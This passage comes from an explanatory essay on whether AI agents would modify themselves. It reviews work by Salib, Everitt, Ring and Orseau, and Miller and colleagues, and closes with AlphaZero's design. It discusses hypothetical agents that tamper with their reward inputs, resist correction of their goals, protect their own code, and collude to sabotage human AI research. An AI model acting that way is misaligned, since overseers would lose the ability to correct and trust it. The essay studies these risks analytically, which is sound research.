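Omohundro also describes substitutes for self-modification, though he presents them as ways around a prohibition. An agent whose designers gave it an aversion to changing its own code might build other agents to do the computations it cannot do itself, or add an interpreted layer on top of its code and change only that layer. Either way, the agent can get much of the benefit of self-improvement without editing its original code.

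### Why an agent might not want a better successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), law professor Peter Salib disputes that capable agents would usually want to improve themselves. The standard argument for existential risk from AI is that a very capable system whose goals conflict with ours would threaten us. Salib argues that such a system would threaten a less capable AI for the same reasons, even if that AI had created it.

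He starts with an AI that makes paperclips and builds a more powerful AI to collect steel for it. The new system begins to take apart the hardware its creator runs on. Giving both systems the same goal may not help. If each gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the better paperclip maker is a stronger competitor.

Salib argues that the AI may not avoid this by retraining itself, even with the same reward function and no second system around, because of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that merely went together with reward during training. He cites an AI that learned to open locked chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so it was worth collecting every key. When researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

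An AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending metal. If it retrained itself, it might turn into a system that values casting metal, which is a faster way to make paperclips. The new system would score higher on the reward function but would be a failure by the original AI's standards. The AI could easily copy the reward function, which is readable code, but it has no simple way to pass on its learned goals, because they are scattered across billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret. Salib adds that the argument is about preserving goals, so it doesn't matter whether the successor counts as the same individual.

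In the break-even example, such a danger can cancel the entire benefit of the change. Suppose that in the bad 10% of cases the changed agent works against the original goal and undoes as much as a good version would have achieved. The expected result per task is then (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.75 = 0.6, the same as before the change, so the agent never makes up for the 20 tasks it lost.

### Three capabilities and their order

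An AI will hold back from improving itself only if it recognises the danger from a more capable successor, and it has no reason to hold back once it can remove that danger. Salib therefore looks at three AI capabilities: self-improvement, recognising the risk from a more capable successor, and aligning that successor (making sure it shares the AI's goals). The AI's behaviour depends on the order in which these emerge.

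| Order of emergence | What the AI does | Salib's first rating of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves itself, then pauses until it can align successors | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves itself without a pause | High |
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can align successors | Low |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can do both | Low |
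| Alignment, risk, improvement | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, improvement, risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib considers the order "risk, improvement, alignment" by far the most likely because he expects AI systems to solve easier problems first. Recognizing the risk requires an AI to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. Deliberate self-improvement requires the same understanding plus advanced knowledge of machine learning. Alignment is harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than to build one that also shares its maker's goals. Salib notes that most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment.

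He therefore predicts that AI progress will plateau for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". If he is wrong about the order, he thinks there may be other grounds for optimism. For instance, if alignment came before self-improvement, it would have to be the easier problem, and humans, who can already improve AI, would probably be about to solve it.

In the table, Salib rates the order "risk, alignment, improvement" as low danger and "alignment, risk, improvement" as high. These ratings are hard to reconcile, because in both orders the AI has the same two capabilities by the time it can improve itself, and should then behave the same way. This doesn't affect his main conclusion, which depends on a different order.

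A more serious problem is Salib's evidence that AI systems can already recognize the risk. He notes that GPT-4 could explain the argument, including how it applies between AIs, but a system can explain an argument without acting on it. The open model that Fan and colleagues tested rewrote its own weights when its task called for it, and many models that can explain Salib's reasoning would presumably do the same. His argument also assumes an agent that plans, so it doesn't apply to the learning programs that drank the whisky in the gridworld. Salib accepts that people might use AI systems that don't recognize the risk to improve AI. He calls this a serious danger but doesn't count it as self-improvement.

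#### Could AIs resist together?

Competition might push AIs to improve themselves even if they all preferred not to, as it seems to push human laboratories to build better models. Salib argues that AIs could co-operate better than people do. They might reveal their code to one another so that each could check what the others intend, and an AI could partly predict what an exact copy of itself would do. The first AIs able to improve themselves might also be few. They might sabotage human research by corrupting data or planting bugs, because a better model from a human laboratory would threaten them and make them obsolete.

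This is the most speculative part of his case, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest. Salib concedes in a footnote that checking another system's plans by reading its code may be a hard interpretability problem. If AIs could solve it well enough to trust each other, they would be much closer to checking the goals of their own successors, and would have less reason to hold back from self-improvement.

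Salib credits the economist Joshua Gans with an earlier formal version of the argument that AIs might have reasons not to improve themselves. Gans assumed that an AI could improve only by building specialised models for accumulating power, and that it could not solve alignment. Salib considers his own argument broader because it needs neither assumption.

### Small changes

Salib's argument works best for a large jump in capability through new training. It applies less well to the coding agent that adds a line about time zones to its prompt. That change involves no training that could teach the agent a different goal. It also doesn't create a second agent that could compete with the first, and reading timestamps correctly hardly makes the agent more dangerous to its former self. The change could still have unwanted effects, but the agent can read the line, test it and delete it.

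Salib discusses two changes that don't require new training. An AI could make millions of exact copies of itself, but if its goal refers to itself, as in "maximise the metal that I bend", each copy is a rival. Large groups also often behave in ways that none of their members intended. The AI could instead run on faster hardware, which Salib calls a relatively limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement. He thinks, though, that great speed might eventually change its priorities. He does not discuss edits as small as a line in a prompt, but his reasoning suggests that a cautious agent would choose those over retraining, and so would still want to improve itself in some ways.

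But the risk from small changes adds up. If each of 50 edits has an independent 1% chance of shifting the agent's goals, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Such a shift may be permanent. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib doubts that an AI could stop just before it happened unless it could closely monitor the relevant parts of itself. Such monitoring is fairly easy for a prompt, since the agent or its developer can compare every new version with the original text, but weights can't be checked this way.

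### What the resource theorem covers

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned part of Omohundro's argument into mathematics. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and picks an action in each. The resources it puts in a region determine which actions it can take there, and some actions produce new resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states, and it always follows the best available strategy.

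Their central result concerns resources in a region that the agent cares about little or not at all. Let $u$ be the best outcome it can achieve elsewhere without extra resources from region $i$, and let $\Delta u_i$ be the largest difference that the state of region $i$ itself can make to its utility. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in the region that gives back all the resources it uses and at some point yields additional ones. If a cheap lunch can supply what the agent needs for a strategy $b$ elsewhere, and

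$$U(b) > u + \Delta u_i$$

then every optimal strategy extracts resources from region $i$. The proof is short: the agent could do better by combining $b$ with the cheap lunch than by any strategy that takes nothing new from the region, even if the region ends up in the worst possible state.

If computing time or write access counts as a resource, an agent would acquire it when it could get it easily and do something more valuable with it. The theorem also fits the machine that sells module B to solve a type-A problem, if the module is treated as a region whose state the machine doesn't care about. It gives much less support to the idea that an agent would change its own policy, since the agent in the model is optimal from the start.

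The other assumptions also leave out most of what made the break-even example difficult. In the model, extra resources never do harm, and the agent can predict exactly what every action will do, so there is no 10% chance of disaster. Only the final state counts, so a delay doesn't matter unless the agent runs out of steps. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a "cheap lunch", because the panels eventually produce as much energy as it took to make them. But their formal definition requires every step to give back what it used, which rules out a temporary loss such as losing 20 tasks now to do better afterwards.

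Finally, the agent in the model is outside the universe it acts on. The model can therefore represent a faster mind only by a special rule, such as letting the agent act every hundred turns at first and more often once it has certain resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such solutions "somewhat ad hoc" and would prefer a model in which the agent is part of its environment.

### Objections that carry over

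In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises this theorem and a later one about keeping options open. He disputes the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, but some of his objections also apply to self-modification.

The most relevant one separates the claim that something would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal from the claim that the agent would pursue it. Bostrom's thesis conflates the two. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, the coding agent could recognise that removing its approval step would speed up repairs and still leave the step in place, because its training also taught it to respect such limits. The first three premises of Omohundro's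 argument show at most that some change would help the agent reach its goal.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume very little about the people who design AI systems. Designers can influence what an agent cares about. If they train the coding agent to place a high value on leaving its scaffold as it is, they raise $\Delta u_i$ for that "region", and a change has to bring a larger benefit to be worthwhile. Thorstad cites work by Dmitri Gallow suggesting that, without substantial assumptions about designers, we can expect agents only to keep their options open, keep their current goals, and leave less of the future to chance. Self-improvement isn't on that list, and an agent that wants to keep its options open has a reason to avoid changes it cannot reverse.

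Thorstad's "wise fool" objection applies only partly to self-modification. He complains that theorists imagine agents clever enough to overpower humanity but model them as too simple to consider the reasons against it. An agent that can redesign its own scaffold can probably also understand why its developer would object, though it may not give that objection any weight. Thorstad's point that the modelled agents lack moral motivation matters less here, because there is usually nothing immoral about correcting one's own prompt.

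Thorstad's strongest demand is for proof that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and he is right that the theorems don't provide it. Claims about self-modification don't have to meet a similar demand, because an agent that saves even one new line to its prompt has modified itself. An incentive far too weak to make an agent seize power could therefore be enough to make it modify itself.

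## Which changes an agent would accept, and whether its goals survive them

The reasoning that leads an agent to want better tools usually also leads it to refuse a new goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, explain this with an agent that makes paperclips and considers making thumbtacks instead. Because it hasn't changed yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. A thumbtack maker would produce hardly any, so the agent keeps its goal.

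Omohundro's argument for goal preservation depends on the same comparison. The agent must be able to predict how it would behave after the change and to judge that behaviour by its current goal, but it needs no special attachment to that goal. Everitt and colleagues modelled agents that lack one or both abilities and compared them with an agent that has both.

### Three ways to value a change

Every action in their model has two parts. One acts on the world, and the other picks the agent's next policy (policy modification) or its next utility function (utility modification). An agent avoids modifying itself by picking the policy or utility function it already has.

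The model lets the agent make any change at any time. No real agent has that much freedom, but Everitt and colleagues wanted a result that would also hold for agents with less.

To choose an action, the agent calculates a value $Q(h,a)$ for each one. Everitt and colleagues define three ways of doing this:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Hedonistic:}\quad & Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{\text{next}}(h') + \gamma\, V^{\pi_{\text{now}}}(h')\right] \\
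\text{Ignorant:}\quad & Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{\text{now}}(h') + \gamma\, V^{\pi_{\text{now}}}(h')\right] \\
\text{Realistic:}\quad & Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{\text{now}}(h') + \gamma\, V^{\pi_{\text{next}}}(h')\right]
\end{aligned}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is the action, and $h'$ is the history after the action and the next observation.
- $u_{\text{now}}$ and $\pi_{\text{now}}$ are the agent's utility function and policy before the action, and $u_{\text{next}}$ and $\pi_{\text{next}}$ are those after it.
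- $V^{\pi}(h')$ is the value of everything that comes later if policy $\pi$ picks the next action. The agent works it out by applying the same formula again.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later results count for less.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the observations that the agent's world model predicts.

The ignorant and realistic agents score the whole future with the utility function they have when they calculate, while the hedonistic agent scores each step with the function it will have after that step.

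Suppose the coding agent's utility function gives 1 for every hour the application works and 0 for every other hour. The application works 90% of the time with maintenance and 40% without it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a score of 1 every hour adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The agent does its maintenance this hour, and in the same step it may replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If it does, it will have no reason to work afterward, so assume it stops.

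If the agent keeps its goal, all three formulas give 0.9 × 10 = 9. They disagree about the swap:

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the swap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 9 | 10 | Swaps |
| Ignorant | 9 | 9 | Either |
| Realistic | 9 | 4.5 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent scores every hour with the new function, which gives even a broken application the maximum of 10. Each hour would therefore score 10 even if the agent correctly predicted that it would stop working.

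The ignorant agent scores the future with its current function but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions. It therefore expects the maintenance to continue whether or not it swaps. It might swap even though it has no reason to, and the application would then fail 60% of the time. Q-learning made a similar mistake in the whisky gridworld, where it valued the whisky as if the agent would still walk straight after drinking it.

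The realistic agent predicts that it will stop maintaining the application after the swap, and it still cares about the application when it compares the options. It expects 0.9 from this hour and 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.6 from all later hours, so it refuses the swap. If its successor kept maintaining the application despite having no reason to, the swap would be worth 9 and the realistic agent would be indifferent too.

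Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and discovers a bug in the interface that lets it type a command to set its utility to 1. A hedonistic agent types the command, and then only needs to make sure that nobody changes its utility function back. The worst outcome of this kind is what they call a survival agent, which cares only about continuing to exist and could be hard to stop. A milder possibility is an agent that doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down.

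### What the theorem guarantees

For realistic agents, Everitt and colleagues prove that self-modification does no harm by the standard of the original goal. Let $\pi_1$ be the agent's first policy, $\pi_t$ the policy it has at step $t$ after any number of changes, and $Q_1$ the realistic value calculated with the original utility function. If $\pi_1$ is optimal, then for every history $h$ that the agent actually reaches,

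$$Q_1(h, \pi_t(h)) = Q_1(h, \pi_1(h))$$

However the agent has modified itself, its next action is exactly as good as the one its original policy would have chosen.

The proof works one step at a time. Suppose the agent considers a new policy that would choose badly after some observation. Its world model gives every observation a nonzero chance of occurring, so the bad choice lowers the expected total. Keeping the old policy avoids that loss, so an optimal agent doesn't install the worse one. Any policy it does install is also optimal, so the same reasoning applies at the next step.

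The proof assumes that neither the utility function nor the world model depends on the modifications themselves. The agent gets no utility from changing itself or leaving itself alone, and the environment reacts only to what the agent does in the world. The proof also assumes that the agent knows exactly which policy each change would install.

The theorem allows self-modifications that leave the agent's choices equally good, such as a rewrite that makes its code run faster, although Everitt and colleagues sometimes summarize it as ruling out self-modification. They count allowing such changes as an advantage over a utility function that penalizes all self-modification, since it would be hard to write a utility function that allows only the helpful changes.

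The realistic formula also shows why a suboptimal agent would accept improvements. If a new maintenance routine would keep the application working 95% of the time from the next hour on, installing it is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 9.45. This is more than 9, so the agent installs it.

An agent that preserves its goal can also preserve a mistake in it. Suppose the company realises that it should have asked for correct answers and not just for a running application. If the new goal would lead to more downtime, a realistic agent has the same reason to resist the correction as it had to refuse the swap. Everitt and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They also note that such an agent may remove its own tendency to explore, because exploring usually reduces utility. The agent could then be stuck with a false picture of the world.

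The theorem doesn't cover the utility function's inputs, either. The chess agent won't change its function to "always 1", but if the function just reads the reward the chess program sends, the agent may rewrite that program to always report a win.

### Agents that control their own inputs

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this gap with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the agent and the world and can alter every observation the agent receives. At first the box passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it at each step. Their agents are idealised versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce and needs more computation than any real machine could perform.

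Three of their four kinds of agent use the box. The reinforcement-learning agent programs it to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It may first have to become fairly sure that it has such a box. If $\bar r$ is the reward it expects to get honestly, it will use the box at the latest when its probability that the box exists exceeds

$$\frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

With an honest reward of 0.5, that is two thirds. It rises to about 91% with a reward of 0.9, because the agent has more to lose if it is wrong.

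The goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations show that it has reached the goal, and each step of delay halves the amount. It therefore programs the box to show the shortest series of observations that counts as success. If that takes three steps and actually reaching the goal takes ten, the agent prefers the box as long as the box has more than a 1 in 128 chance of working. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly, so it programs the box to produce observations that are easy to predict.

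The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many theories about its environment as possible, and it learns most from observations it didn't expect. It learns nothing about the environment from observations it programmed into the box, so it has no lasting use for the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that this might be the most suitable design for a general AI. But their argument shows only that the agent wouldn't deceive itself, and an agent that seeks knowledge above everything else could do a lot of damage through its experiments.

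In a second model, the agent's code is part of the environment, so both the agent and its surroundings can change it. All four agents then have a reason to protect their code, because a damaged agent can no longer collect what it is after. Ring and Orseau compare them with a survival agent, which gets 1 point for every step at which its original code is intact. In a simple case where the only alternative to the original code is a program that always sets the box to show a reward of 0, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like the survival agent, because both get the maximum score as long as the original code is running.

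The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a conflict between using the box and watching for threats, because using it means replacing their view of the world. The reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and still see everything else. The other two may each look for a safe place before using the box. The knowledge-seeking agent also avoids damage, but staying intact isn't enough to achieve its goal.

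Ring and Orseau present most of these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as proven theorems. Everitt and colleagues don't count using such a box as self-modification, because it changes the evidence without changing the agent. The difference hardly matters to the company whose application is down. Miller and colleagues think that such an agent hasn't abandoned its goal, and that its designers were wrong about what the goal was. If an agent's goal is to maximise the number on a meter, faking the reading serves that goal perfectly, and preserving the goal will keep the agent faking it.

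### Small errors that grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped the assumption that the agent always finds the best action. Their agent may pick an action whose expected total is up to $\varepsilon$ below the best one. If it can't modify itself and its error stays within $\varepsilon$ in every situation, it never has more than $\varepsilon$ to lose from there on. If it can modify itself, the loss from step $t$ onwards can be as large as

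$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where the second term is the most that any agent could achieve, so a loss of that size means losing everything.

Discounting causes the growth. At the start, the agent counts a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. It can therefore choose a plan that leads to a disastrous change far in the future and still be within $\varepsilon$ of the best plan. In the example with $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.1 is 1% of the maximum of 10, and the possible loss reaches 10 after 44 steps. For an agent that takes one step an hour, that is less than two days. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the error is again 1% of the maximum, the possible loss reaches the maximum after about 460 steps.

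Tětek and colleagues also examined agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function or world model. These errors don't build up in the same way, because such an agent refuses any change that looks worse by its almost correct standards, so its standards stay as they were. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent whose utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step loses no more than 0.2 out of a possible 10, however long it runs. An agent whose predicted probabilities are off by at most 0.01 loses no more than about 1.65.

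The world model in these results covers only the environment, and the agent is assumed to know exactly what each change would do to itself. The results therefore seem reassuring only for agents that are ill-informed about their environment. A coding agent that edits its prompt may misjudge how the new wording will affect it. The model's definition of "knowledge" doesn't cover that kind of error, so an agent that makes it belongs with those whose losses can grow.

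These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate. They also assume that no operator corrects the agent. A developer could compare the agent's results each day with those of its first version and restore that version if they got worse, which would interrupt the growth. The agent itself may not be able to do this reliably, since its reasoning about its own errors can also contain errors. How often agents that rewrite themselves drift in practice is a separate, empirical question.

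### Changing a goal to win trust

A perfectly rational agent may also want a new goal if other agents will treat it better for having one. Omohundro allowed for this case in 2008, and Miller and colleagues work it out in detail. Omohundro also allowed for two rarer exceptions, in which an agent has preferences about the form of its own utility function or storing the function takes too many resources.

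In one thought experiment, an AI promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Once she has, the AI no longer benefits from giving her the reward. Alice foresees this and treats the AI badly. If the AI could visibly change its utility function so that breaking a promise would be very painful for it, Alice would believe the promise, and the AI would do better even by its old utility function.

Alice responds to the AI's goal itself, so the AI's best course of action includes changing that goal, rather than keeping it and acting as if it had the new one. Miller and colleagues therefore expect an agent to change its goal mainly if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe the goal. An agent powerful enough to ignore everyone else would not have this reason to change its goal.

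In another example, two agents have to split $100 and get nothing if they disagree. An agent that would find less than $80 unbearable, and can prove it, will probably get $80, but two such agents paired together get nothing. Suppose that uncommitted agents split the money equally, and that a share $q$ of all agents have made this commitment. A committed agent then expects $80(1-q)$ dollars and an uncommitted one $50(1-q) + 20q$, so the commitment earns more only if fewer than 60% of the others have made it.

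Being unable to lie can also be a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues describe an AI defending a castle that is as likely to be strong as weak. If attackers know the AI can't lie, they will treat its silence as a sign of weakness and destroy the castle whenever it is weak. If they know it might lie, they only raid the fields. If a raid does 1 unit of damage and destruction does 10, the AI loses 5 units on average when it can't lie and 1 when attackers know it might.

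This doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because the theorem assumes that the environment doesn't react to modifications as such, and Alice does. The agent still judges the change by its present goal, as the goal-preservation argument requires, but here adopting a new goal serves the present one better.

How much of an AI's old goal survives depends on its competition with other AIs. Miller and colleagues imagine many equally advanced AIs that need the same scarce resources, and any AI slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies. If an AI can gain resources by giving more weight to being a good ally, the survivors will end up giving almost all the weight in their goals to being good allies, unless they can agree on a limit.

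A series of sensible changes can even reverse a goal. For example, a paperclip-making AI and a thumbtack-making AI might form an alliance in which each adopts a goal that values both products equally. A powerful third AI that likes thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal. Both agree because they expect enough extra thumbtacks to make up for the lost paperclips. The original paperclip maker now wants to get rid of paperclips, although it approved of each change at the time.

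To prevent this, the first AI could have added a clause to its new goal forbidding any later change that would be worse by its original goal. But allies would trust it less if its old goal still controlled its future changes. They also have to consider that it might be faking the change or have hidden a program that will later restore the old goal. An AI that can sign an enforceable contract doesn't need to change its goal at all.

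### Agents that are unsure of their goals

An agent that has become more intelligent than the people who made it might discover that they gave it its goals. It would conclude that it is better placed to choose those goals only if it had a preference about where goals should come from. An agent that only wants paperclips has no such preference, and the origin of its goal doesn't affect the number of paperclips.

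This reply is convincing if the agent has a fixed utility function. People generally don't have one. They are often confused about what they ultimately want, and they revise their aims by thinking about them. If the most capable AI systems that engineers can build turn out to be similar, many of them may change their goals through reflection. This would be common, but it wouldn't be an instrumental strategy, because the agents wouldn't be revising their goals to achieve some further goal. Less capable systems may also change their goals by accident, because keeping a goal stable is difficult.

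An agent can be unsure what its goal is without being willing to change it. Suppose the coding agent doesn't know whether "Keep this working" refers to uptime or to correct answers. If its final goal is to do whatever the company meant, finding out serves that goal, and the agent will protect its ability to learn.

The result is different if the agent starts with a guess as its utility function and overwrites it as it learns. Suppose its first guess is uptime. If it keeps learning, there is a 50% chance that from the next hour on it will aim for correct answers instead, and uptime will fall from 90% to 70%. By its present goal, learning is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) × 10 = 8.1, while switching off the learning is worth 9. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent would turn itself into one that no longer learns.

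### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent makes no mistake by abandoning its goal. The other exceptions leave in place the premise that it does. Their argument concerns means-rationality (choosing suitable means to an end), not ends-rationality (having good reasons for the end itself). The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, because it is supposed to hold whatever an agent's final goal is.

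One of their examples is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. Nobody offers her cake on Monday, and that night she abandons the goal. On Tuesday someone offers her a piece, and she declines. According to Southan and colleagues, she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time.

One objection is that Ronya's mistake happens on Monday night, when she ensures that she won't eat the cake. A critic in the online discussion of the paper gives the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She knows this but doesn't press it. The critic holds that agents are means-irrational when they fail to take a necessary means to their goal, not when they fail to reach it. Pressing the button is necessary, and Marian still wants a blue wall when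 she decides not to press it.

Southan and colleagues accept that it would normally be irrational for an agent to deprive itself of something it will need later, but they make an exception for the goal itself, because the agent then fails only after it has given up the goal. The disagreement is about whether having a goal can be a means of achieving it, as having a brush can. The critic seems to have the better case. If Marian threw away her only brush on the first day, she would be acting irrationally at that moment, whatever she wanted on the second, and losing the goal would stop her work just as surely.

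In the same discussion, Southan defended a narrower claim than some readers had assumed, namely that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid AI systems to drop their goals. Keeping a goal is usually rational, and the paper doesn't predict that AI systems will drop theirs. An AI might also keep its goals for other reasons, such as values from training that include a concern for what it will do in future.

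Another participant compared two ways of adding up the future:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\sum_t V_t(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $V_t$ is the rating the agent would give a state under its values at time $t$, and $t_0$ is the present. An agent that maximises the first sum protects its goals, like the realistic agent. An agent that maximises the second wants to switch to very easy goals, like the hedonistic agent. The participant knew of no satisfactory formula for an agent that knows its goals might change and is indifferent to the change.

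Southan suggested that an agent could judge the future by its present goal but disregard any failure that happens after it has lost that goal. This doesn't make the coding agent indifferent either. If it drops the goal, only the current hour still counts. When it counts successes, keeping the goal scores 9 and dropping it scores 0.9, so it would keep the goal. When it counts failures, keeping the goal scores −0.1 × 10 = −1 and dropping it scores −0.1, so it would prefer to drop the goal. Southan could fairly answer that the paper is about what rationality requires, not about maximising a total. But engineers who want an agent that accepts correction would still need a rule for it to follow.

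Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* supports a weaker form of goal preservation. It argues that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards keeping its desires, even if those desires were picked at random. Southan and colleagues could accept this, because a bias is weaker than a requirement. A bias is also enough for Bostrom's thesis, which claims only that many intelligent agents will probably keep their goals.

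## Why chess and Go programs do not modify themselves

Everitt and colleagues' theoretical agents can make any change to themselves at any step. Chess and Go programs are at the opposite extreme. They pursue a goal with superhuman skill, yet there seems to be no recorded case of one rewriting its own code to win more games. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, is convenient to examine because DeepMind published its design in detail.

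### How AlphaZero works

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm that was given the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but no examples of good play. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game. The chess copy trained for nine hours, then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and lost none.

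AlphaZero's neural network is a function

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

where $s$ is the position on the board and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The output $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and $v$ estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

In chess, the input is a stack of 119 grids of 8 × 8 squares. They record where the pieces are now and were in the previous seven positions, whose turn it is, who may still castle, and the counts needed to apply the draw rules. Each of the 4,672 entries in $\mathbf{p}$ stands for one way of moving a piece from one square. Most of these moves are illegal in any given position, so the program sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the rest.

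AlphaZero runs a tree search before each move rather than simply playing the move its network ranks highest. During training, the search consists of 800 simulated lines of play from the current position. Each simulation continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network estimates the value of that position, and the program includes the estimate in the running average for every move along the way.

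*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) gives the rule by which the search selects a move in position $s$:

$$\arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + c \cdot P(s,a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b n(s,b)}}{1 + n(s,a)} \right]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value of move $a$ so far, $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network assigns to it, $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The sum is the total number of tries across all moves in that position.

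Suppose $c$ is 1.25 and the search has tried moves in a position 100 times. It has tried move A 80 times, with an average of 0.20, and the network gives A a probability of 0.5. It has tried move B only 4 times, with an average of 0.15 and a probability of 0.1. Then A scores 0.20 + 1.25 × 0.5 × 10/81 ≈ 0.28 and B scores 0.15 + 1.25 × 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.40. The search tries B next, although A has the higher average. As it tries B more often, B's bonus shrinks, and the search goes back to A unless B's average has risen.

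*Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) traces this rule back to an older one called UCT, whose bonus is $C\sqrt{\log N / n}$, where $N$ is the number of tries in the position and $n$ is the number of tries of the move. That bonus is infinite for an untried move, so UCT eventually tries every move. AlphaZero may leave some moves untried, because a move to which the network gives a probability of 0.0001 still has a bonus of only about 0.0035 after 800 simulations. During training, the program therefore adds random noise to the probabilities in the current position so that it sometimes tries unlikely moves.

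AlphaZero then plays a move. In training it picks one at random in proportion to how often the search tried each, and in matches it plays the one that the search tried most. When a training game ends, the program records the result $z$ as −1, 0 or +1 and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ holds the search's probabilities for the moves and this $c$ is another constant, which controls how strongly the program discourages large weights. If the network estimated a position at 0.6 and the player went on to win, the squared term is 0.16, and it falls to zero as the estimate approaches 1. The logarithm term falls as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search. The search improves on the network's first guess, the network learns to imitate the search, and the next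 search starts from a better guess.

### Constant change without a choice

AlphaZero went through 700,000 weight updates in its nine hours of chess training, or about 22 per second, so in a loose sense it changed itself constantly. But none of the 4,672 entries in its move output stands for updating its weights. A separate part of the system makes the updates, and the part that picks moves cannot trigger, block or redirect them.

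The training system for AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program, tested each new version against the best previous one and replaced the old version only if the new one won more than 55% of their games. This test was also outside the player, and Silver and colleagues dropped it for AlphaZero, which always plays with its latest weights.

AlphaZero's moves do affect its weights in one way, because every training game becomes training data. A player could in principle steer its games towards certain positions to influence what it learns. But the search values each move only by the expected result of the current game, so even a player that represented the connection between its moves and its later weights would have no reason to use it.

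AlphaZero therefore lacks at least two of the four things that a chosen self-modification needs. Its intermediate aims, if they can be called that, are all board positions, so none can concern AlphaZero itself. It also cannot find out that a change to itself would matter, because its input contains nothing about its weights, its search or its computer. The channel through the training data exists, but AlphaZero cannot make use of it.

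AlphaZero comes closest to meeting the requirement that its evaluation favour self-modification. The evaluation favours whatever leads to wins, and a better version of AlphaZero would win more. If an action that improved its play in the current game were available, the evaluation would favour it.

### Which restriction does the work

AlphaZero's actions, world model and goal are all narrower than the coding agent's. We can imagine widening each one separately to find out which of them keeps AlphaZero from modifying itself.

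Suppose DeepMind had added a 4,673rd move that let a player skip its turn once per game, after which each of its searches would run 1,600 simulations instead of 800. The input would include extra grids showing which side had used the move, like those showing who may still castle.

At the start of training, the network's move probabilities are random, and the noise makes the search try unlikely moves, so one side will use the new move in some games. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero plays better with more thinking time. If this benefit outweighs the lost turn, the side with the longer search will win slightly more often, and the network will learn to assign higher values to that side's positions. Because the new move leads to these positions, the search will try it more often, and the network will learn to propose it. In quiet positions, where losing a turn does little harm, AlphaZero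 would probably come to use the move regularly.

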